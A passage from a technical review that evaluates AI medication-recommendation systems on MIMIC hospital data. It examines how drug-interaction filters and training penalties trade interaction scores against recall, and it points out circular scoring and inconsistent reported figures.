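| MIMIC-III, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 97% | 87% | 13% |
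| MIMIC-III, Qwen3-32B | 52% | 53% | 76% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III, Gemma3-27B | 51% | 45% | 74% | 0% |

For interactions, the filter clearly beat the random-deletion estimate in only two of the eight comparisons, and one of those is the doubtful Qwen3-32B row. For contraindications, it beat the estimate by a wide margin everywhere except in that row. The contraindication check therefore identifies the drugs it is meant to find, but the interaction results are not good evidence that the model did better than chance at choosing which drugs to delete.

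This is surprising, because a filter with access to the interacting pairs should easily beat random deletion. One likely reason is that the table marks so many pairs. If nearly every drug on a list interacts with several others, deleting any one removes about as many interactions as deleting another. The model's instructions may also matter, since they favor keeping drugs the patient took before, even those in many flagged pairs.

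The estimate is rough for three reasons. First, the average number of drug pairs depends on the squares of the list lengths, and Wang and colleagues report only the average length. Two patients with eight drugs each have 56 pairs in total, while a patient with four drugs and a patient with twelve have 72. If the lengths of GPT-5.2's lists had a standard deviation of three drugs both before and after the filter, 54% of the pairs would remain instead of 48%. The filter would then be almost exactly as good as random deletion.

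Second, the cap at 1 can hide real improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed an average of 15.80 drugs on MIMIC-IV, which make about 117 pairs, while an average recorded prescription has about 37 pairs. A typical Claude list therefore reaches the cap once about a third of its pairs interact, and the filter could have removed many interactions beyond that point without changing the score. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably understate the filter's effect, and the other models' figures may do so to a lesser extent.

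The third problem is that Wang and colleagues, unlike Agarwal and colleagues, did not compare lists of the same length. SafeRx-Agent's generating agents attach a confidence score to each proposed drug, so Wang and colleagues could have deleted as many of the lowest-confidence drugs as the check removed and compared the results. They could also have reported the pairwise DDI rate, which would show whether the remaining drugs interact less often with each other.

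List length also affects the comparison with doctors. GPT-5.2's filtered lists scored slightly better than the recorded prescriptions (0.28 against 0.30), but they were shorter, and six drugs make 15 pairs while nine make 36. Both scores divide by the number of pairs in the recorded prescriptions, so lists as short as GPT-5.2's would score about 0.13 if their drugs interacted as often as the doctors' choices do. The filter reduced interactions to the level of ordinary hospital practice by shortening the lists, but the remaining drugs still interacted with each other more often than the doctors' choices did.

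### SEMPA without its rules

Jiang and colleagues tested SEMPA with and without its final rules on 100 MIMIC-IV hospital stays. The DDI rate was 0.0172 with the rules and 0.0181 without them.

The difference in the rate of interacting pairs is 0.0009, while the full system's results varied by 0.002 over six runs. Jiang and colleagues give a much wider spread of 0.014 for the version without rules, which may describe variation between patients instead. SEMPA prescribes 19.5 drugs per patient on average, which make about 180 pairs. If the difference is real, the rules would remove about one interacting pair for every six patients.

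SEMPA's loose interaction limit probably explains why. It allows an average severity of up to 0.5, at least 27 times the average in the version without rules, assuming the DDI rate and the limit use the same interaction list.

The rates from Jiang and colleagues' test of five limits on 200 patients show no trend:

| Interaction limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI rate | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

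The loosest limit gave a lower rate than the strictest. Jiang and colleagues retested the default settings while varying three other parameters, and the default results ranged from 0.011 to 0.013, a wider spread than the 0.0009 difference they attribute to the rules.

SEMPA's DDI rate is 77.5% lower than that of SafeDrug, a trained recommender with a rate of 0.0764. Nearly all of that reduction comes from SEMPA's retrieval and debate steps, which run before its logical rules are applied. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, the version without the rules achieved more than 98% of the reduction. The result therefore gives little support to their suggestion that fixed logical rules can sometimes control interactions better than training does.

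The ablation doesn't measure the benefit of SEMPA's other rule, which bans drugs that act on listed proteins. The DDI rate can't measure it, and Jiang and colleagues don't report contraindication rates with and without the rules.

The same experiments show why a low DDI rate alone is poor evidence of safety. When Jiang and colleagues removed the critic, the DDI rate fell to exactly zero, but Jaccard fell by 40%. They explain that the proposer, with no critic to challenge it, produced a short and very cautious list that left some of the patient's conditions untreated. ReAct, a general method in which a single model alternates between reasoning and using tools, had the next-lowest DDI rate in the paper, 0.0005, but a Jaccard of only 0.094.

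### Scoring a filter with its own table

SafeRx-Agent's filter looks up interactions in a table made from TWOSIDES, and Wang and colleagues score the output with the same table, so the improvement they measure is partly guaranteed. If the table instead marked a random 30% of drug pairs as interacting, the filter would flag those pairs, the model would remove some of the drugs, and the score calculated from that table would improve, but patients would be no safer.

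The score also can't reveal errors in the table. If the table wrongly marks a safe pair of drugs as interacting, a filter that removes one of the two gets a better score, even though the patient may have lost a useful drug. If a dangerous pair is missing, the filter doesn't flag it and the score doesn't count it. Fan and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a low DDI rate is evidence of avoiding known risks, not of safety in general.

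The same problem affects methods that choose the whole set of drugs under an interaction limit. Agarwal and colleagues draw both the limit and the measured rate from one TWOSIDES table, so the rate is certain to stay near or below the limit. They avoid the problem by treating the rate as a condition of the test and comparing methods on accuracy. They also note that the table omits severity, dose, timing, the reason for the prescription, allergies, organ function and what happened to the patient. Xiao and colleagues also use one interaction file to choose drugs and to score them, so HEM-Med's lower DDI rate shows mainly that its penalty works as intended.

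Scores also vary with the interaction table used, whatever system is being tested. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a DDI ratio of 8.26% for recorded prescriptions in MIMIC-III and 7.89% in MIMIC-IV. The rates under Wang and colleagues' table are roughly three to four times as high, though they are for different selections of patients.

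The interaction rate in doctors' recorded prescriptions is a more useful reference point than zero. GenRxR, the system in the study of rare medications, had an interaction rate of 8.29% on MIMIC-III and 7.71% on MIMIC-IV, so its recommendations interact about as often as doctors' prescriptions by the same table. HEM-Med's 8.31% is about 70% of the rate for the recorded prescriptions in the same test. SEMPA's 1.7% is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues' main comparison has no row for recorded prescriptions. If doctors' prescriptions scored about 8% by the same measure, SEMPA would be avoiding many combinations that doctors accept, some of which are standard treatment.

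A simple way to reduce circularity is to filter with one source, such as TWOSIDES, and score with another, such as DrugBank or a professional database. The measured improvement would probably shrink, because interaction databases agree poorly. The size of the drop would be useful to know, because an interaction that a second source confirms is more likely to be real. None of these studies reports testing its check this way.

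### SEMPA's outside audit

Because SEMPA's rules and its DDI rate both rely on DrugBank, Jiang and colleagues audited its prescriptions against two sets of criteria that doctors and pharmacists use for older patients. The American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria (2023) list drugs that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. STOPP/START lists prescriptions that a doctor should consider stopping (STOPP) and treatments that a patient with a given condition should normally receive (START).

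SEMPA's prescriptions had 61% fewer Beers flags and 58% fewer STOPP flags than those of RETAIN, a neural recommender from 2016. They also included 34% more of the treatments that START recommends, such as blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat and a raised risk of stroke.

START counts omissions, so a system that looks safe only because it prescribes little would do badly on it. SEMPA's lists were 20% shorter than RETAIN's (19.50 drugs against 24.42), which can explain only a small part of the fall in flags.

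The comparison also favors SEMPA because RETAIN had the highest DDI rate of the four trained recommenders in the paper. SafeDrug, which was designed to avoid interactions, would have been a harder test. Jiang and colleagues give only relative changes, so the audit's results could be based on a few flags or on hundreds. They don't say how many of the 100 patients were 65 or older, or whether a program, a language model or a clinician applied the criteria.

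The criteria also name particular drugs, while RETAIN predicts broad ATC groups. Someone had to choose a specific drug for each group before applying the criteria, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe how. A poor choice could get RETAIN flagged for drugs it never specifically recommended.

In intensive care, even a careful audit against the Beers Criteria may flag a doctor's reasonable decision. In six of the 23 cases where SEMPA agreed poorly with the recorded prescription, the criteria conflicted with the usual first-line treatment, for example on whether to give benzodiazepines (sedatives) to a patient with delirium. The two model instances kept debating these cases until they ran out of rounds.

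Jiang and colleagues also asked two language models, GLM-5 and GPT-4o, to rate the safety of each system's prescriptions from 1 to 5. GLM-5 gave SEMPA 4.11 and RETAIN 3.22, while GPT-4o gave them 3.50 and 2.90. SEMPA runs on GLM-5, so the smaller difference in GPT-4o's ratings is better evidence. The ratings depend on how accurate the judging model is about drugs rather than on an interaction table.

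The audit and the ratings both compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of SEMPA's final rules. Jiang and colleagues would have to audit the same prescriptions before and after applying the rules to measure that effect. The rules barely changed the DDI rate, so such an audit would probably find few differences unless the protein rule removed drugs that are harmful in ways the DDI rate doesn't measure.

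## What the check costs in recall

SafeRx-Agent's filter deletes some drugs that the patient's doctors had ordered. On MIMIC-IV, recall fell by 7% to 19% relative to its value before filtering for three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, and roughly a quarter to a third of the deleted drugs were on the recorded prescription. The fourth model's figures contradict each other. The harm from losing an ordered drug depends on whether the patient needed it and whether another drug replaced it, which recall doesn't measure.

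### SafeRx-Agent's accuracy before and after the filter

| MIMIC-IV, before → after | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jaccard | Drugs per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.3837 → 0.3160 | 0.4489 → 0.5210 | 0.4138 → 0.3934 | 0.2570 → 0.2631 | 8.71 → 6.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5515 → 0.5103 | 0.3557 → 0.3611 | 0.4325 → 0.4229 | 0.2650 → 0.2617 | 15.80 → 14.40 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.3978 → 0.3239 | 0.3789 → 0.4374 | 0.3882 → 0.3722 | 0.2446 → 0.2512 | 9.65 → 6.79 |
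| Qwen3-32B | 0.3277 → 0.3418 | 0.3939 → 0.3576 | 0.3578 → 0.3495 | 0.2276 → 0.2212 | 7.38 → 6.51 |

The check removed about 7% of the correct drugs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had proposed, and more than a sixth of those proposed by each of GPT-5.2 and Gemma3-27B. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a small drop in recall in exchange for higher precision, which is fair for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for the other two models.

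With GPT-5.2, the filter also cancelled the F1 gain from the rest of the system. A single plain prompt had an F1 of 0.3935. SafeRx-Agent's specialist agents and their reviewer raised this to 0.4138, and the filter lowered it to 0.3934. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3-27B, the filtered lists still had a clearly higher F1 than the plain prompt.

On MIMIC-IV, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose lists the filter brought closer to the recorded average of 9.17 drugs. Lists much shorter than that limit recall. GPT-5.2's lists averaged 6.18 drugs after filtering, so even if every drug were correct, they would cover only about two thirds of an average recorded prescription.

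### What the filter removed

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted drugs the doctors had prescribed, but their figures allow an estimate. Precision multiplied by list length gives the average number of prescribed drugs on a list. For GPT-5.2, that is 0.4489 × 8.71 = 3.91 before the filter and 0.5210 × 6.18 = 3.22 after it. The filter therefore removed an average of 2.53 drugs per list, about 0.69 of which the doctors had prescribed.

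| MIMIC-IV | Correct drugs, before → after | Drugs removed | Of these, prescribed | Share prescribed | Share if the filter deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 → 3.22 | 2.53 | 0.69 | 27% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.62 → 5.20 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma3-27B | 3.66 → 2.97 | 2.86 | 0.69 | 24% | 38% |

If drugs were deleted at random, the expected share of prescribed drugs among the deletions would equal the precision of the unfiltered list. All three models did better than random deletion, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly. For comparison, the repair methods that Agarwal and colleagues tested removed between 1.4 and 2.0 prescribed drugs per patient from much longer lists.

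The estimate's one weak point is that the figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are inconsistent. Dividing the number of correct drugs by recall should give the average length of the recorded prescriptions, which is published as 9.17. It gives 9.17 to 9.19 for Gemma3-27B but 10.19 for the other two models. Wang and colleagues don't explain the extra drug. Using recall and the published average instead gives shares of 25% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the conclusion is the same.

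The filter reduced interactions no more than random deletion did, but it kept more of the prescribed drugs. The instruction to keep drugs from the previous admission could explain both results. Doctors often continue a patient's drugs, so the drugs this instruction protects are more likely to be on the recorded prescription. They can also be the ones with the most flagged interactions.

These shares also explain why precision rose while F1 fell. Deleting drugs raises precision if the share of correct drugs among the deleted ones is lower than on the whole list. F1 equals twice the number of correct drugs divided by the sum of proposed and recorded drugs, so deletion raises it only if that share is below half the current F1, a threshold of about 19% to 22% for these models. The actual shares, 24% to 30%, lie between the two thresholds for every model.

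Jaccard rose for GPT-5.2 and Gemma3-27B, although it normally moves in the same direction as F1. Wang and colleagues average Jaccard over patients, so a patient with three drugs counts as much as one with twenty. If they had pooled the drugs of all patients, GPT-5.2's Jaccard would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.24. The filter therefore probably raised the score for patients with short prescriptions and lowered it for those with long ones, who tend to be sicker. But the reported changes are small (at most 0.007), and the test used only one generated list per patient.

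On MIMIC-III, Jaccard fell for all four models. The filter was also worse there at telling incorrect drugs from correct ones. About 23% of the drugs it removed from GPT-5.2's lists were correct, compared with 30% expected from random deletion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 18% and 19%. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues developed their prompts on MIMIC-IV.

An earlier step in the same system was much better than the safety filter at choosing which drugs to delete. In that step, a reviewing model merges the specialists' proposals and removes drugs that the patient's record doesn't support. In the test with Gemma3-27B, it removed 6,625 drugs, of which 11.7% were on the recorded prescription, compared with about 30% of all the proposals. Of the drugs the safety filter removed with the same model, 24% were on the recorded prescription.

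The filter checks for drugs that carry a risk, but doctors routinely prescribe these, for example heparin and aspirin after a heart attack. The reviewer checks for drugs the patient has no reason to take, which doctors seldom prescribe. It also reads the full record, while the filter's prompt contains little besides the drugs and the flags. The filter might lose fewer necessary drugs if its prompt gave the reason each drug was on the list.

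### Why the Qwen3 figures are unreliable

Qwen3-32B's recall on MIMIC-IV rose from 0.3277 to 0.3418, which deletion alone can't cause. Replacement drugs can't fully explain the rise either, because that explanation is inconsistent with the other figures in the table.

Precision times list length and recall times the 9.17 recorded drugs both give the number of correct drugs on an average list, so they should agree whether the filter deleted drugs, replaced them or did both. For Gemma3-27B they agree to within 0.01. For Qwen3-32B the first falls from 2.91 before the filter to 2.33 after it, while the second rises from 3.01 to 3.13, which leaves them 0.8 drugs apart.

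At least one figure in the filtered row must therefore be wrong, or the figures come from different sets of patients. In the same row, the weighted interaction score is higher than the yes-or-no score, which the formulas don't allow. If the precision and list length are right, two thirds of the drugs the filter removed were correct, which is far worse than deleting drugs at random, but if the recall is right, the filter didn't reduce recall.

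Some of the MIMIC-III results for the open models have a similar fault. The paper's formula calculates F1 from precision and recall alone. Gemma3-27B's filtered lists had a precision of 0.2479 and a recall of 0.2567, which give an F1 of 0.2522, but the table has 0.2146. Both Qwen3-32B rows have the same problem. The F1 scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 match their precision and recall, so those results are better evidence of how much the filter reduces recall.

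### Harm by omission

A drug list can harm a patient by including a drug the patient should not have, such as metformin in severe kidney failure (harm by commission), or by leaving out a drug the patient needs, such as a blood thinner for someone whose irregular heartbeat could cause a stroke (harm by omission). A filter that only deletes drugs can reduce harm by commission, but it can't reduce harm by omission and may add to it.

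Omission appears to be the more common failure in AI medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by their balance of benefit and harm. The AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

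The actions in that benchmark include tests, referrals and counselling as well as drugs, so the 80% may not apply to drug lists. Wu and colleagues treat precision as a measure of avoiding errors of commission and recall as a measure of avoiding errors of omission, with more weight on severe errors. On these measures, nearly all the models did worse on recall than on precision, and SafeRx-Agent's filter lowers recall further.

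*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from commission separately, with higher scores for greater harm. Claude Opus, another language model, gave GPT-5.2 average scores of 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. If GPT-5.2 leaves out drugs to a similar degree, a filter that deletes 29% of its list targets its smaller problem and worsens the larger one.

A medication list can look safe because it leaves drugs out. Without its critic, SEMPA produced lists with no interactions but a 40% lower Jaccard, which Jiang and colleagues call a harm of omission. SEMPA's final rules don't appear to reduce accuracy. Jaccard was 0.3116 with them and 0.2954 without them, a small difference that is probably due to variation between runs, since the rules rarely change a list.

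The critic itself caused omissions, including in the eight cases where its warnings led the proposer to drop a whole class of drugs instead of lowering a dose. The critic weights treatment coverage and safety equally, at 30% each, but it did not penalise the lost coverage in these cases because a list without the risky class got the highest possible safety score.

In the published transcript of the 71-year-old man with heart failure, for example, the critic advised cutting his gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, from three doses a day to two because of his kidney disease. The proposer agreed, but in the same round it deleted gabapentin and eight other drugs that it considered low priority. One of the eight was omeprazole, although his record listed acid reflux, which omeprazole treats. The critic gave the shortened list its highest score of the debate and raised no further concerns.

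Evidence from patients is more mixed. *Prevalence of potentially inappropriate prescribing in community-dwelling older adults* applied the STOPP/START criteria to people in a long-running Irish study of ageing. Those taking a drug advised against in STOPP were more likely to go into hospital and to lose physical function in the following years. Those lacking a drug recommended in START had more visits to doctors and emergency departments, but the study found no evidence of more emergency admissions or greater loss of function.

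These are associations, and the drugs omitted in the Irish study were mostly long-term preventive ones, such as ACE inhibitors for heart disease and vitamin D for osteoporosis. In intensive care, a missing antibiotic can do harm within hours. A filter for hospital use therefore needs to distinguish drugs that can wait from those that can't, and none of the interaction tables includes that information.

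### Replacing drugs instead of deleting them

A system that replaces a flagged drug could in principle avoid the loss of recall. The main evidence comes from PRISMATIC, whose safety agent sends each violation back to the drafting agent to find a substitute. Ling and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, then removed one component at a time.

| GPT-4o | Prescriptions free of interactions | Recall | Precision |
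|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISMATIC | 98.20% | 56.81% | 60.11% |
| Without the safety agent | 78.98% | 41.25% | 50.22% |
| Without the agent that checks for untreated complaints and duplicates | 82.91% | 44.13% | 49.65% |
| Plain prompt, no agents | 89.13% | 29.11% | 25.72% |
| MedPrompt, a more elaborate prompt | 94.92% | 51.30% | 49.11% |

SafeRx-Agent's filter improved safety scores but lowered recall. In PRISMATIC, adding the safety agent made prescriptions more often free of interactions and also raised recall by about 16 percentage points. PRISMATIC calls this measure "overlap rate" and calculates it for each patient before averaging. The fall in interactions doesn't seem to come from shorter lists. Recall divided by precision, a rough measure of length relative to the recorded prescription, is about 0.95 for the full system and 0.82 without the safety agent.

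However, the ablation overstates what the safety check does. Without its safety agent, PRISMATIC's team of agents produced interaction-free prescriptions less often than a single prompt to plain GPT-4o, so the reduced system doesn't show how a model performs unchecked. Ling and colleagues don't explain why it did worse. The full system's gain in interaction-free prescriptions over plain GPT-4o is 9 points, less than half of the 19 in the ablation. Its gain over MedPrompt is about 3 points, along with 5.5 points in recall.

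Removing the other critic, which doesn't look for interactions, hurt both measures almost as much. This suggests much of the benefit comes from having any second round of criticism, not from the safety check specifically.

Replacing removed drugs by score alone recovers only part of the lost recall. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, the added drugs made up for about 40% of the prescribed drugs removed by greedy repair and about 59% of those removed by the exact method. A better test of replacement would give the same flagged lists to two versions of one system, one that could only delete drugs and one that could also substitute a drug for the same condition. SafeRx-Agent would suit this test well because its prompt already has a field for replacements.

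### What recall measures when the reference is past prescribing

All of these losses are measured against what doctors ordered. A system that reproduced every recorded MIMIC-IV prescription exactly would have recall and precision of 1 and the same interaction score as the doctors, 0.30. Deleting any drug from its output would lower recall, even if the drug was a prescribing error and the deletion prevented an injury. Some of the 0.69 prescribed drugs per patient that the filter removed from GPT-5.2's lists may have been ones the patient was better off without.

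Prescribing errors are common enough for this to matter. In the Irish study, about a third of the older adults took at least one drug that STOPP advises against, most often aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, or two drugs of the same class. More than a third were not taking a drug that START recommends. The participants lived at home, so the rates in a Boston hospital may differ, but a reference based on actual prescriptions still includes some drugs that patients should not take and omits some that they should.

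The opposite error occurs when a filter removes a drug that the patient needed but the doctors hadn't ordered. In Wang and colleagues' example of an 87-year-old woman with a heart attack and high cholesterol, the reviewing step (not the safety filter) removed a statin that two of the specialist agents had proposed, on the grounds that it wasn't a priority given her acute illness. Statins are standard treatment after a heart attack, although the evidence is thinner at her age, so doctors could reasonably disagree. Because her recorded prescription didn't include a statin, the analysis counts its removal as correct. The doctors' list for the man with reflux didn't include omeprazole either, so dropping it didn't lower SEMPA's recall.

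Equivalent drugs also distort the measure. If drug names have to match exactly, SEMPA's switch from warfarin to apixaban for that patient counts as one drug wrongly added and one missed. Ling and colleagues found the same problem in PRISMATIC's errors. A doctor may choose among drugs with similar effects based on cost, the patient's tolerance or what the hospital stocks, none of which are recorded in the admission note.

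Matching by drug class counts such substitutions as correct, which changes the scores considerably. Jiang and colleagues report a Jaccard of 0.3116 for SEMPA using exact names, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.48. Using level-3 classes, they report an F1 of 0.73. But class matching also counts some real mistakes as correct. Warfarin, apixaban, heparin and low-dose aspirin all share the level-3 code B01A, so a system that gave this patient aspirin instead of warfarin would get full credit, although aspirin protects much less well against strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat.

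Recall also counts all drugs equally, which favours systems that recommend what hospitals prescribe to almost everyone. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GAMENet, an older neural recommender, gave essentially the same 25 drugs for nearly all of the 100 patients. Its Jaccard score was 0.3013, only about 0.01 below SEMPA's. One patient had HIV, and only SEMPA proposed drugs against the virus.

A more useful measure would count the diagnoses that the filter leaves untreated. Wang and colleagues already have most of the data for this. Their agents propose drugs by consulting MEDI, a table that links 3,031 drugs to the conditions they treat, and a program could check the filtered list against the same table. For the invented patient in the first section, this check would show that deleting metformin leaves his diabetes without a drug, while deleting the proton pump inhibitor leaves all three diagnoses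 as well treated as before. Recall doesn't change in either case, because his doctors had ordered neither drug.

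## Why check afterwards rather than train the model or trust it

A filter that checks recommendations afterwards also deletes needed drugs, so there must be a reason to prefer it to training the recommender to avoid interactions or trusting a capable language model to avoid them unaided. Wang and colleagues conclude from their tests that neither alternative is enough and that reliable recommendation needs a separate safety check. Their evidence supports the claim about language models better than the claim about training. They don't mention the strongest reason for a separate check, which is that the usual training penalties cover pairs of drugs but not contraindications.

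### Interactions inside the model: GAMENet and SafeDrug

Researchers were building interaction data into medication recommenders before they used language models for the task. GAMENet, a neural network from 2019, stores drug knowledge in two graphs, one linking drugs that doctors have prescribed together and the other linking drugs that interact. According to the survey *Knowledge-based Biomedical Data Science 2019* (2019), the interaction graph came from TWOSIDES and kept only the 40 most severe types of interaction. GAMENet merges the two graphs into a memory that it uses to score drugs for a patient. An interaction graph gives the network information about interactions but doesn't by itself limit how many the output may contain.

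Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, objected that earlier models handled interactions indirectly, so a developer couldn't control the resulting rate. SafeDrug adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L_ddi = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives drug i, and Dᵢⱼ is 1 if drugs i and j interact and 0 if they don't. If the model gives heparin 0.9 and aspirin 0.8, the product for that pair is 0.72. Lowering aspirin to 0.3 cuts it to 0.27. The full loss combines this penalty with L_acc, which measures how far the predictions are from the recorded prescription:

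L = β L_acc + (1 − β) L_ddi

The weight β depends on the interaction rate r of the set the model currently predicts, a target rate γ and a constant K:

- β = 1 if r ≤ γ
- β = max(0, 1 − (r − γ)/K) if r > γ

Suppose γ is 6% and K is 0.05. For a set at or below 6%, training optimizes only for accuracy. At 8.5%, β is 0.5 and the two terms count equally. At 11% or more, β is 0 and training optimizes only for removing interactions. Yang and colleagues took the idea from the controllers that hold a machine at a set point.

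On MIMIC-III, SafeDrug's recommendations had 19.43% fewer interactions than those of the best earlier models and a 2.88% higher Jaccard score, both in relative terms. But the target applies only during training. For a new patient, SafeDrug recommends every drug above a probability threshold without checking the result against the target. The penalty also treats all listed interactions alike, and only the accuracy term protects combinations that doctors choose on purpose.

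### How unsafe the trained models are

Wang and colleagues trained four recommenders of this kind to predict ATC-L4 codes. On MIMIC-IV, GAMENet had a DDI-B of 0.7516, DrugDoctor 0.7010, KEHGCN 0.6134 and SafeDrug 0.5869, compared with 0.3013 for the recorded prescriptions. They cite these scores as evidence that a training loss can't reliably control interactions.

The models also proposed between 16.5 and 23.9 drugs per patient, while doctors had prescribed 9.17, and DDI-B rises with the length of the list. SafeDrug's 16.53 drugs make about 128 pairs, while an average recorded prescription has about 37. If SafeDrug's drugs interacted with each other as often as the doctors' choices do, its lists would have about 39 interacting pairs and the score for an average patient would reach its maximum of 1, but SafeDrug scored 0.59. This estimate is rough because it uses average list lengths, but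 it suggests that SafeDrug's choices interact with each other less often than the doctors' do.

A second test of the same two models supports the same conclusion. In *Awaken the Giant*, Lv, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the models to predict level-3 codes and measured the pairwise DDI rate, the kind of rate that SafeDrug's loss is designed to control.

| MIMIC-IV | DDI-B, Wang and colleagues | Drugs per list | Pairwise DDI rate, Lv and colleagues | Drugs per list |
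|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded prescriptions | 0.3013 | 9.17 | 7.93% | 11.98 |
| GAMENet | 0.7516 | 23.92 | 7.92% | 15.26 |
| SafeDrug | 0.5869 | 16.53 | 6.69% | 12.38 |

SafeDrug ranks as safer than GAMENet in both tests, but the tests give different results for how the models compare with doctors. SafeDrug looks about twice as risky as the recorded prescriptions in the first test and about 16% safer in the second. The tests use different interaction tables, patients and formulas, but list length is an obvious part of the explanation. In Lv and colleagues' test, SafeDrug's lists are almost exactly as long as the doctors', so training doesn't have to produce overlong lists. These recommenders give each drug a probability, so a developer can raise the threshold for including a drug until the lists have a realistic length. Wang and colleagues could have compared the models that way.

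SafeDrug's loss also works on data from outside Boston. In *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, Li, Pan and Qi (2026) tested both models on MIMIC-IV and on intensive-care records from Northwestern in the US (NWICU) and Salzburg in Austria (SICdb).

| | GAMENet, DDI rate | SafeDrug, DDI rate | GAMENet, F1 | SafeDrug, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
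| MIMIC-IV | 6.84% | 5.67% | 0.5715 | 0.5613 |
| NWICU | 12.16% | 8.02% | 0.5037 | 0.4574 |
| SICdb | 13.56% | 5.83% | 0.5919 | 0.5480 |

SafeDrug had a lower interaction rate than GAMENet on all three, and its rate on the Salzburg records was less than half of GAMENet's. It also had a lower F1 each time. The models differ in more than their loss functions, but the pattern suggests that a training penalty reduces accuracy much as a filter does.

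The penalty covers only drug pairs, not contraindications. In Wang and colleagues' test, SafeDrug had a Contra-B of 0.0083 and GAMENet 0.0165, against 0.0043 for the recorded prescriptions. After adjusting for list length, SafeDrug's drugs were contraindicated about as often as the doctors' were, and GAMENet's about one and a half times as often. A model trained to imitate prescriptions can learn the doctors' habit of avoiding contraindicated drugs, but nothing in this kind of training pushes it to avoid them more often than the doctors did.

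### Training language models to prescribe

Language models that haven't been trained to recommend medication often recommend too many drugs. *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MIMIC-III patients whose doctors had prescribed an average of 22.93 drugs. GPT-4 proposed an average of 85.83, and the open model LLaMA-3 proposed 150.94, nearly every drug it could choose from. GPT-4 found 82% of the prescribed drugs, but only 23% of the drugs it proposed had been prescribed.

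Their system, LAMO, adapts an open language model by training a small set of added weights on recorded prescriptions and clinical notes. It proposed 23.66 drugs on average, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.65. Shorter lists leave fewer chances for an interaction, since 86 drugs make about 3,600 pairs and 24 make fewer than 300. Newer models overprescribe less even without such training. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt proposed 11.62 drugs where doctors had prescribed 9.17, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still proposed 19.70.

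FLAME puts the interaction penalty into a reward. After its classifier has drawn up a list, a second model edits it one drug at a time. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* trains this second model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward. The value of a list is

φ = Jaccard − a × (pairwise DDI rate) − b × (share of proposed drugs outside the permitted vocabulary)

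where a and b are weights. In the usual version of this training method, every drug in a list gets the same reward, whether it was a good choice or a bad one. FLAME also rewards each step by how much it changes φ. The paper proves that giving the reward step by step leads to the same best policy as giving it all at the end, so the steps can make learning easier without changing its goal.

The invented patient from the first section shows how the interaction weight can mislead. Suppose the list so far has heparin, metoprolol and atorvastatin, all of which his doctors ordered. The model adds aspirin, which they also ordered and which interacts with heparin. It then adds metformin, which they did not order and which his kidney disease rules out.

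| Step | Change in Jaccard | Change in DDI rate | Reward if a = 0.5 | Reward if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add aspirin | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0% to 16.7% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| Add metformin | 0.80 to 0.67 | 16.7% to 10% | −0.10 | 0.00 |

When the weight on the interaction rate is small, the reward favours aspirin and discourages metformin, as it should. When the weight is large, metformin gets a higher reward than aspirin, because adding a drug that interacts with nothing on the list lowers the pairwise interaction rate. FLAME's reward has no term for contraindications that could correct this.

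Lv and colleagues' own system, GiantMed, leaves the language model untrained and first uses a trained recommender to give every drug a probability. GiantMed accepts the confident predictions and sends only the borderline drugs, with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, to the open model Qwen3-8B. The prompt includes the patient's diagnoses and procedures, three similar past visits and a list of interactions among the borderline drugs. Qwen3-8B then revises the probabilities, and the system recommends every drug that reaches 0.5.

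Lv and colleagues ran GiantMed with and without the list of interactions, using two different recommenders as the guide.

| MIMIC-III | Recommender alone | With Qwen3-8B's revisions | With revisions and the interaction list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug, DDI rate | 6.75% | 6.94% | 6.52% |
| SafeDrug, Jaccard | 50.62% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| MedAlign, DDI rate | 7.29% | 7.41% | 7.19% |
| MedAlign, Jaccard | 53.90% | 56.85% | 56.63% |

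In both cases the language model's revisions made the lists more accurate but slightly raised the interaction rate. Adding the list of interactions brought the rate below its starting level but lowered the Jaccard score by about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The effects are small, but they support Wang and colleagues' view that a model's own judgement needs to be supplemented with outside data.

However, the list of interactions covers only pairs in which both drugs are borderline. If SafeDrug scores heparin 0.95 and aspirin 0.45, Qwen3-8B decides about aspirin without the information that it interacts with heparin, which is already on the medication list.

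### Adjusting the penalty from the lists a model produces

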